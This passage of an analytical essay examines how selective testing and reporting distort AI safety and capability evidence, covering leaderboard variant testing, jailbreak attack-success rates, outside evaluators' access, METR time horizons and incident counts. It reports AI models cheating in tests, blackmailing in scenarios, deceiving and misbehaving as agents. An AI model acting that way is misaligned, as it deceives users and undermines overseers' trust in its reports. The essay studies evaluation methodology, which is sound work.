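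If a competitor has an equally safe model but tests only one variant, it will typically report about 10%. A journalist could then write that attacks on the first company's model succeed 40% less often. Neither company has published a false number, and a reader who looks only at the two system cards cannot tell what happened. A simple 95% confidence interval around the first company's 6% would run from about 2.7% to 9.3%, which excludes the true rate of 10%.

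If the variants' true rates do differ, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, the lowest measured rate will be about 4.4%, and the variant that produced it will have a true rate of about 7.2%. That variant is safer than the developer's average candidate, so the developer has good reason to release it. But attacks on it will succeed about 1.6 times as often as the developer reported.

Larger tests reduce the effect of luck. With 2,000 attacks per variant instead of 200, the lowest of 20 results from equally safe variants would be about 8.8% instead of 6%. Using the same attacks for every variant also reduces it, because a set that is unusually easy to resist then affects every result instead of favoring one variant. The noise in the formula includes only what differs between variants. If the variants were exact copies that always gave the same answer to the same prompt, all 20 would get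 the same result on the same attacks.

If a developer compares variants on a single set of attacks, the winner may be the one that best resists those attacks, and it may do worse on others. It may also have a low attack-success rate because it refuses more harmless requests. Running the winner on new attacks would give an unbiased estimate of its attack-success rate, and a separate test on harmless requests would show whether it refuses too much.

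A safety result can also stay wrong for longer than a leaderboard score. Chatbot Arena collects new votes after a release, so a score inflated by luck tends to fall back toward the model's true level. A system card usually reports a test once, and the error remains if the developer never reruns that test on the released model.

The bias reverses when a developer reports its worst result, as Anthropic does for some dangerous capabilities. By the same formula, the highest score from several snapshots will tend to overstate that snapshot's ability. Comparing Anthropic's model with one from a company that tests only its final model would therefore make Anthropic's look more dangerous than it is.

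*The Leaderboard Illusion* shows that companies tested many variants privately when a leaderboard let them, and that outsiders learned how many only by questioning anonymous models for three months. It does not show that any company has published the lowest of several attack-success rates, but outsiders can find out even less about safety tests that a developer runs on its own computers.

### Models that stop competing

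The operator also decides how long each model stays in the competition. It had officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles between March 3 and April 23, 2025. They called these 205 "silently deprecated". At most 47 of them were on the official list, so the operator retired at least 158 without notice.

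By the paper's count, 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of models with publicly available weights were inactive or officially retired. The operator has to retire old or weak models at some point to make room for new ones, so these figures alone don't show that it treated anyone unfairly. But retiring models can affect the scores of those that remain.

This happens because people's questions change. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that left before then keeps a score based on the old mix of questions, and its old battles still affect its opponents' scores.

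The researchers demonstrated this by simulating four imaginary models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. The first 1,000 battles were mostly on the first task, and the next 1,000 were mostly on the second. When all four models played throughout, B's later losses to D counted against it. When the researchers retired D halfway through, B avoided most of those losses and was ranked too high, while D was ranked too low. The win rates are invented and extreme, so the simulation shows how retiring a model can change a ranking but doesn't measure how much it changed the real one.

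Retiring models can also leave two groups of models with no matchups connecting them, either directly or through shared opponents. The votes then contain no information about which group is better. The researchers showed in another simulation that such gaps can put models in the wrong order, but they didn't establish that the real leaderboard had split into separate groups.

### What Arena has changed

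LMArena accepted some of the criticism. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, as amended in 2025, explicitly allowed all developers to test multiple variants before release. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models from June 15, 2025, and all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 1.

In its first reply, Arena proposed marking a score as provisional until the model received 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. But the rule it adopted covers every model tested anonymously before release. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 18, 2025 these models have carried a "preliminary" tag until they get enough fresh votes, though Arena does not specify how many.

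The tag warns readers about the luck but does not remove it from the score. Arena could remove it by counting only votes cast after release. It has the means to do so, since in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward.

Arena's current policy, last updated on April 30 (Arena, 2026), also addresses substitutions like the one with Llama 4. A developer that wants its model listed shortly before public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Once Arena begins testing a model that is already public, the developer cannot stop the test or keep the score off the leaderboard.

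With unreleased models, developers can still test several variants, receive the scores privately and withdraw a variant before its test is finished. The minimum number of votes is 1,000, although Arena says it typically collects more. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the score of every variant tested, but the policy doesn't require this. It also doesn't require Arena to publish the number of variants, so outsiders still lack the number they would need to estimate how much of a new score is due to luck.

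The lack of that number matters because Arena can correct for biases when it has the relevant data. In May 2026 it began counting votes from a new kind of battle and noticed that voters favored the model on the left. They also favored models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena was able to add a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry model because it had recorded where each answer appeared and which company's model had come before.

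Arena has since begun to measure safety too. On October 8, 2026, it launched the Arena Alignment Index, which according to Arena's *Product Changelog* tracks unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion by AI agents in real use. The index covers 27 models and 90,000 sessions. Arena lists Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models, although Grok cheated in 50.9% of runs in Gray Swan's test. The two tests measure different behaviors in different situations, so both results could be right. If developers can test unreleased variants on the index and choose which score appears, its safety scores will have the same problem as the original leaderboard's popularity scores.

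## Which results get published

Developers and their contractors have reasons to withhold test results that make a product look dangerous. Academic researchers, journals and journalists have the opposite incentive, because a new attack that works attracts more attention than an experiment that finds no problem.

Outsiders rarely learn about results that companies withhold, but companies sometimes say they ran a test without reporting the result. Meta, for example, said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological-threat and cyber capabilities but did not share the results, which may have been reassuring. Companies also publish findings that embarrass them. Anthropic, for instance, reported that Apollo Research had advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4.

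Nobody seems to have a good count of the AI safety experiments that go unpublished because researchers found nothing. Weak statistical habits probably add to the problem. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If 20 teams each try a useless jailbreak, and each has a 5% chance of getting a result that looks like success, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Readers may then see a paper about that "success" and nothing about the failures.

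An attack that works is dangerous no matter how many others failed, so security engineers can learn a lot from a literature full of successful attacks. The lack of published failures is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know how often attacks work or whether defenses are improving.

### Why the two filters don't cancel

The two biases point in opposite directions, but they offset each other only by coincidence. Suppose that 20% of all safety tests have bad results, whoever runs them. Companies publish 75% of their good results and 20% of their bad ones, while academics publish 20% of their good results and 75% of their bad ones. The share of published results that are bad then depends on how many tests each group runs:

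| Tests run by companies | Tests run by academics | Share of published results that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 20% |
| 500 | 100 | 10% |
| 100 | 500 | 36% |

In the first row, the biases cancel out only because the two groups run the same number of tests and have exactly opposite habits. Nothing ensures this balance in the real world.

Even in the first row, only the overall average is right. About 6% of the companies' published results are bad, compared with 48% of the academics'. If the companies had mostly tested whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, and the academics whether agents sabotage their work, readers would think that models fail sabotage tests almost eight times as often as refusal tests, even though they fail both 20% of the time.

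### How outside evaluators get access

Independent evaluators could correct some of this, but they need a developer's permission to test a model before release. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies give this access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". Evaluators worried about losing access might soften a report or choose less provocative tests even if no one at the company asks them to.

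Access is often limited too. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, and testers often have to share one connection with a usage cap. Until recently, outside groups often tested only the final version of a model shortly before launch, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that limited access, information and time can make evaluations less rigorous. They note that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

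Short tests are more likely to miss rare behavior, which makes a model look safer. If a model does something dangerous in one in 1,000 sessions, an evaluator who runs 100 sessions a day has an 88% chance of seeing it in three weeks, but a 26% chance in three days.

Developers can also influence which topics outsiders study. OpenAI describes its outside testing as open-ended and says each team applies its own methods. For GPT-5, it coordinated external assessments in areas such as autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning and hacking. These are serious risks, but even many outside tests in these areas reveal little about other topics, such as privacy or bias.

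Researchers who test models without a developer's cooperation have other problems. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper whose many authors include Percy Liang and Arvind Narayanan, lists the lack of legal protection for third-party evaluators, the shortage of official channels for reporting flaws, and the absence of a culture of reporting them. A researcher who fears a lawsuit may decide to keep a finding private.

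Some evaluators also take money from the companies they evaluate. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a developer whose outside testers included METR and Apollo Research said it had sometimes paid private consultants, but that "payment is not conditioned on the content of their findings". This policy removes the most obvious incentive to report favorable results, though consultants may still hope for another contract.

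### What the contracts allow

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce to examine its safety work from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

The nonprofit research lab Transluce published the main terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can examine a handful of OpenAI models, including at least one available only inside the company. They can also review some of OpenAI's private alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of compute and must approve the staff who take part.

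Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

The ban on publishing results about internal models applies whatever Transluce finds, so readers at least know these results are missing. Redactions are harder to interpret, because OpenAI requests them after reading the report. If it asked to remove more of the unfavorable evidence than the favorable, the remaining evidence would be skewed in its favor. Transluce can partly guard against this by saying publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined.

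Apollo Research has negotiated a similar right. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this agreement an essential part of the pilot. Such an explanation helps readers judge how much to trust the published evidence, though it doesn't restore the evidence that is missing.

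Critics say OpenAI promised more access than it has given. Its CEO, Sam Altman, had said in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must tell OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

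Von Arx's objection matters for selective publication because an assessor can check the tests that OpenAI provides but may not learn about an unfavorable one that nobody mentions. Conversations with employees are one of the few ways to discover such a test. Still, the arrangement gives outsiders more than they had before. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed it for that reason in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but argued that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

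The timing of publication can also change what readers learn. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This protects users, because attackers can exploit a published flaw that hasn't been fixed. But a report that describes only the fixed model omits the failure, and one that describes only the original flaw makes the current model look worse than it is. A useful report would give the results from before and after the fix, with dates.

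Governments also keep some results and methods secret, as the UK's AI Security Institute long did. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has an almost entirely secret framework for deciding which frontier models companies can release. The group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages in September 2026, but officials had redacted nearly everything of substance. If the government holds back some models, the public sees only those that passed, without knowing the criteria.

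### The Belfer Center study

Publishing an unfavorable finding should pressure a company to fix the problem. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that companies fix the problems reported.

Casper and his colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classified 211 of these findings as adverse, meaning empirical results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

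The researchers found no specific and proportionate company response to 154 (86.0%) of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. They counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and had explicitly attributed it to the finding.

The study found a documented response to 14% of the findings, but companies may have acted on more. The 154 findings without one would include any flaw that a company fixed quietly, or fixed publicly without crediting the evaluator. The 14% is the share of findings that companies acted on, multiplied by the share of those actions that they documented and credited. Companies could have acted on 70% of the findings and documented a fifth of those actions, or acted on 20% and documented 70%. Companies in the first case would be much safer than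 those in the second, but the public record would look the same.

Companies may fix some problems without announcing it, since most of the providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied don't describe changes in the behavior of existing models. Companies may also avoid describing a new safeguard because the description would help people get around it, but a company that has done nothing can give the same reason for its silence.

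The findings come from the public record too, so the study could not include results that governments withhold or evaluators cannot publish. It therefore understates how responsive companies are if they fix privately reported problems more often than published ones, and overstates it if secrecy lets them leave problems unfixed.

Of the 1,120 findings, 211 (19%) were adverse, but that share is not the rate at which frontier models fail safety tests, because evaluators chose what to look for and what to publish. A finding could also be counted as not adverse for reasons other than a good result, such as not concerning an identifiable model.

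Government responses were also rare on the public record. Casper and his colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, with binding action in only one case. Their main conclusion is only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to third-party findings in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. This is still a serious problem for anyone deciding whether to trust a model, because a fix provides little reassurance if nobody can verify it.

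### One attempt or several

A company that publishes a result still chooses which number to report. Google DeepMind gave a model one attempt at each task in its only test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

An increase this large is possible if the model succeeds only occasionally. If a model has a 15% chance of solving each task, and its attempts are independent, its chance of solving a task at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.85^k. With eight attempts this is 73%. But if the model always solves the same 15% of tasks and never solves the rest, it will score 15% however often it tries. (This treats the score as a success rate, which is a simplification if a test gives partial credit.)

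Both scores can be correct, since they measure different things. A research team that can easily check the model's work can run it several times and keep the best result, so the higher score is a better guide to how much the model could speed up the team's research. The lower score is more useful to someone who has to rely on the first answer.

For a dangerous capability, the score from the best of several attempts is usually more relevant than the single-attempt score, because an attacker can try again. A company that reports only the lower, single-attempt score may make its model look safer than it is, even if it chose that method before seeing any results. The same company could use the higher score in an advertisement. Comparing one company's single-attempt score with another's best of several would be even more misleading.

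Evaluators also choose the software around the model, which OpenAI calls the harness. This software affects how the model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests and got better work out of the model, raising its score on one set from 5% to 100%. The model still lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, but Meta's original tests had not established that.

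Deadlines can influence which result a company reports even if nobody is trying to mislead. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes a hypothetical company that plans ten trials shortly before a launch, loses three to technical problems, and reports the results of only five of the remaining seven because everyone is ready to release the model. If the model behaved dangerously in three of the seven, the correct rate is 43%, but the company could report anything from 20% to 60% depending on which five it kept. Choosing the five without looking at the results would avoid bias but waste two valid trials.

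### Evidence against strong selective reporting

If AI companies trained heavily toward the benchmarks they publicize, or published only their flattering scores, their models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and found no statistically significant difference. Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of the authors, and the others work at Epoch AI.

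Their method puts models and benchmarks on one scale, even if no single benchmark covers every model. It assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, OpenAI's o3 had a capability of 2.51 and GPT-5 had 2.65, and the best models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year.

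To test for selective reporting, Ho and colleagues called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight major AI companies had publicly reported a score on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the ones companies ignored tended to be newer and harder. This left nine optimized-for benchmarks, which they compared with ten others.

They then estimated each model's capability separately from the two sets. They included one benchmark, the anchor, in both sets to keep the estimates on the same scale, and repeated the comparison with different anchors. On average, estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks. The paper describes this as a sixth of a year's progress, but at 0.55 units a year it is closer to a fifth, or about 2.6 months.

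To test whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers randomly divided the benchmarks into two sets 100 times for each anchor. Gaps as large as the real one were fairly common. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, all above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

With so few benchmarks, though, the test could have missed a substantial effect. The paper doesn't estimate how large, but its results allow a rough calculation. If random gaps are normally distributed around zero, a gap of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.22 implies a standard deviation of about 0.10 for a two-sided test or 0.16 for a one-sided test. The gap would then have to reach about 0.19 or 0.26 units, respectively, to be significant, which is four to six months of progress. A real effect would have to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months, for the test to have an 80% chance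 of detecting it.

An error of that size would matter little in a chart of ten years of AI progress, but a lot in a comparison between competitors. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other, so selective reporting could have changed their order without producing a significant result.

Averaging across companies could also hide selective reporting. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. If each company publicizes only the tests that suit its models, its announcements will make those models look better than they are, even if the average across all models barely changes.

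The design is better at detecting training toward a benchmark than at detecting withheld scores. Epoch AI runs three of the nine optimized-for benchmarks itself, so a company could not have kept a bad score on those out of the data by omitting it from an announcement. The results are therefore good evidence against a very large distortion in the capability scores Epoch collects, but weaker evidence about what companies leave out of their own reports.

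They are weaker still as evidence about safety reports. Only one of the nine optimized-for benchmarks, a hacking test called Cybench, directly measures a dangerous capability, and none measures how often a model lies or sabotages its work. Companies also have different incentives for safety tests. A company usually wants a high score on a coding test, but it may prefer a low score on a test of whether its model can help make a biological weapon, since a high score could force it to add safeguards or delay a release.

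## How selection distorts claims about safety trends

A published average can rise or fall even if every model behaves exactly as it did before. In the earlier example of 100 models, half with a 10% failure rate and half with 40%, the published mean was 16% because developers published results for 80% of the safer group and 20% of the other. Changing only the second number moves the mean:

| Less safe models published | Their share of published results | Published mean |
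|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2 of 42 | 11.4% |
| 20% | 10 of 50 | 16% |
| 80% | 40 of 80 | 25% |

If the less safe group's publication rate falls from 20% to 4%, a journalist could report that failures have fallen by more than a quarter. If the rate instead rises from 20% to 80%, the journalist could report that failures have risen by more than half, even though the increase only brings the published mean up to the true mean.

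The average can even improve while every model gets worse. Suppose the safer models now fail 12% of the time and the less safe models 45%, but only two of the less safe models have published results. The published mean then falls from 16% to 13.6%. Keeping the original four-to-one mix gives 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 45% = 18.6%, which correctly shows that safety got worse. This adjustment requires knowing which group each model belongs to.

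### METR's time horizons

The best-known chart of AI progress, from METR, plots models' "time horizons" against their release dates. It measures capability, but people concerned about safety use it to judge how soon AI systems could do long, dangerous projects on their own.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR has skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, runs each model on every task several times, and fits a curve:

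P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The model usually works much faster than the humans did.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2025. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the test had too few long tasks.

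*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on November 20, includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models continued to improve exponentially on some capabilities but were weaker at tasks that require judgment. In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

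### How the tasks shape the trend

One of the original paper's main authors explained for METR that its test builders mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. He acknowledged that this could introduce selection bias. If the builders guess well, models will improve rapidly on the test soon after it appears. Tasks that look too hard for AI for another decade are less likely to be included. The original tasks also had to be easy to grade automatically, which makes similar tasks easy for developers to train on.

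An update in January 2026 shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, then re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before:

| | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
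| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The models were the same, but the older ones now looked weaker and the newer ones stronger, so the trend became steeper. Horizons grow 4.6-fold a year with a doubling time of 165 days, and 6.9-fold with a doubling time of 131 days. METR attributes the change mainly to the tasks, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The two trends also use slightly different sets of models, and the new doubling time is just within the old confidence interval. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at about 196 days, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for the three earliest models.

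The trend is less sensitive to errors in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in those times and for humans' failed attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons changed more. For instance, counting the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

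Individual horizons near the top of the test are especially sensitive to small changes. In March 2026, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon using only tasks that had never been public, and it fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. In another check, METR counted Opus 4.6 as succeeding at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This lowered the horizon to nine hours, even though it improved the model's results, because the curve no longer had to be shallow to fit a few failures on easy tasks.

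Even equal steps on the chart may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

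### Charting only the record-setters

The blog post *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's method makes a smooth exponential trend almost inevitable, partly because METR mainly adds models it expects to push the frontier. It also objects that most of 2025's progress was on tasks one to four hours long, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range.

A chart that includes only record-setting models can be slow to reveal a slowdown. Suppose that record horizons of one, two and four hours arrive six months apart, and then no model sets a record for 18 months. A line fitted to the records would still show a doubling time of six months throughout the stall. If the next record is eight hours, the fitted doubling time rises to 10.5 months. A reader who notices the gap between points would see the slowdown sooner.

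But frontier models are the right population for a claim about the frontier, and adding dozens of small, cheap models would answer a different question. A METR employee, replying to the post in a personal capacity, showed that an exponential trend also appears with a different curve. He attributed the trend to the tasks' lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rising at a roughly steady rate. If he is right, the shape of the trend depends more on the tasks than on leaving out weaker models.

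A bigger problem for claims about the frontier is that some frontier models are missing. METR warns readers not to treat *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as a complete record of the most capable models, because its capacity is limited. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time-horizon estimate. METR says it publishes every estimate it can stand behind once the model is public, so these gaps are not evidence that it withholds disappointing results. But if a missing model would have set a record, METR's chart puts the frontier too low.

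The trend also appears outside METR's own tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks, along with data on Tesla's self-driving software. In science questions, math contests and programming, horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates, while self-driving horizons took about 20 months to double. These results make it unlikely that the growth is peculiar to METR's tasks, but the objection about record-setters still applies, because METR again fitted the trends only to models that set records.

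METR notes that benchmark developers may also favor areas where they expect progress soon. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures but warned that the acceleration might not be general. The measures were concentrated in programming and math, which companies had deliberately targeted. The gap between tests and real work could be large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

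METR's series is strong evidence that the best models have rapidly become more capable at well-defined software tasks. The exact doubling time depends on which tasks METR includes, and the series doesn't show whether models have become more or less likely to misbehave.

### When a test becomes too easy

Most benchmarks stop being useful within a few years because the best models all get nearly perfect scores. Ho and colleagues built their common scale partly for this reason. Evaluators then replace the old test with a harder one, and scores on the two tests aren't comparable.

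The same thing happens with tests of bad behavior, except that the scores bunch up near zero. Anthropic's blackmail test, for example, can't show much further improvement in Claude, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had a blackmail rate near zero. Suppose an evaluator replaces such a test with a set of more tempting scenarios, and gets these (invented) results:

| Model | Misbehavior on old test | Misbehavior on new test |
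|---|---|---|
| A (2025) | 20% | not tested |
| B (early 2026) | 4% | not tested |
| C (mid-2026) | 1% | 30% |
| D (late 2026) | not tested | 18% |

Model C was evaluated on both tests, and on the new one D misbehaved less than C. But a chart of each model's first published score would show 20%, 4%, 1% and 18%, which looks like an alarming relapse. Without C's score on the new test, nobody could tell whether D's 18% reflected a worse model or a harder test.

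Evaluators who run both tests on several models during the changeover can link the tests statistically, as Ho and colleagues did for capability benchmarks. Their method assumes that the benchmarks measure a single underlying ability, which is less plausible for safety, where two benchmarks can rank the same models very differently. A company could also have trained model C to do well on the old scenarios, which would make the new test look harder than it is.

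Evaluators can't always get missing results by testing older models later. When METR changed its tasks, some older models were no longer publicly available, and testing GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required significant changes to the software that lets models use tools. The older models that evaluators can retest are therefore also a selected group.

### The Transparency Index's fall from 58 to 40

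The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including training data, risks and safeguards. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that earlier progress had deteriorated.

The companies had changed between the two editions. Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI and the BigCode project were in the 2024 index but not the 2025 one, which added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. Averaging the published scores for each group separately shows how much this mattered:

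| Developers | 2024 average | 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| All developers in that edition | 57.9 | 40.7 |
| The nine in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| The five only in 2024 | 62.6 | – |
| The four only in 2025 | – | 21.5 |

For the nine developers in both editions, the average fell by about 6 points instead of 17. Nearly two-thirds of the fall therefore came from replacing fairly transparent developers with secretive ones. The newcomers' lower scores are not surprising, because the 2024 edition covered only developers that had agreed to prepare a report for the index, while the 2025 edition also scored some that had not.

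Even the smaller fall may partly reflect the researchers' revisions to their indicators. They added new ones about how companies acquire data, how people use the models, and how companies monitor that use, so a developer could disclose as much as before and still lose points. Separating changes in disclosure from the effect of the revisions would require rescoring the nine developers on only the indicators that stayed the same.

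Even so, something probably did get worse at some companies. Seven of the nine scored lower in 2025. Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 and Meta's from 60 to 31 are too large to attribute easily to the new questions, though Amazon's two-point fall could easily be due to them. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95.

The index's earlier rise holds up much better when only the developers in both editions are compared. The overall average increased from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, with both editions using the same 100 indicators. The average for the eight developers in both editions rose from about 39 to 58, so the change in membership explains little of the improvement. But the procedure also changed. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked developers to submit reports. These reports sometimes disclosed information for the first time, so part of the increase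 came from the new procedure.

### Counting incidents

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). It is tempting to conclude that OpenAI's agents were at their worst in early summer, or that they misbehave more than those of companies that have published no cases. The count doesn't support either conclusion, because it depends on four things:

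published cases = sessions × misbehavior rate × share detected × share published

Suppose a company's agents run ten million sessions in one quarter and misbehave seriously in one of every 100,000, which makes 100 incidents. If the company detects 20% of them and publishes 10% of those, the public learns of two. A year later, the agents run 40 million sessions but misbehave half as often, which makes 200 incidents. The company now has better monitoring and a new disclosure policy, so it detects 50% of them and publishes 20% of those, and the public learns of 20. The published count has increased tenfold even though the rate of serious misbehavior has halved.

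The total number of incidents still doubled in this example, which matters to the people affected. Someone deciding whether to use the agent would care more about the rate per session. Readers can't calculate either number from the 19 cases without knowing the number of sessions and the shares of incidents that OpenAI detected and published.

Reporting delays can also make incidents appear to decline when their rate hasn't changed. A company needs time to find, investigate and write up an incident, so by mid-October it may have published most of what it will ever publish about June and very little about September. A fairer comparison would count only the cases published within a fixed period of each incident, such as 90 days, and would wait until that period had passed for every month compared.

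Treating the total as a safety score would also reward companies for looking less carefully or publishing less. A company that reports zero incidents may have well-behaved agents, poor monitoring or a policy of not disclosing incidents.

### Comparisons that hold up better

The most reliable trends come from running the same test, in the same configuration, on models from the same developers at each date. Gray Swan could produce such a trend by continuing to run the 25 scenarios in its cheating test on each company's new models. It would need to compare models that have the same role in a company's lineup, since switching from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Neon would look like a huge improvement at Google even if both models had been available all along.

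Using the same tasks also makes the comparison more precise. If two scores each have a standard error of 5 percentage points and their errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of 5 × √2, or about 7.1 points. If sharing the tasks gives the errors a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls to 5 × √(2 − 1.6), or about 3.2 points. An improvement of 8 points could easily be due to chance in the first case, but would be fairly convincing in the second.

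The software around a model is part of the configuration being tested and can affect the results. When METR moved to a different evaluation framework, it ran five models on the same set of old tasks in both frameworks. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Some of this was noise, but GPT-4o did significantly worse in the new framework. If METR had tested older models only in one framework and newer models only in the other, it could have mistaken differences between the frameworks for progress or decline.

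A fixed test gets easier to train for as it ages, so evaluators need to keep at least some tasks private. About 85% of METR's tasks were private in March 2026. Evaluators can also add new tasks each year and report results on the old and new tasks separately, which would show whether an improvement extends beyond the old tasks.

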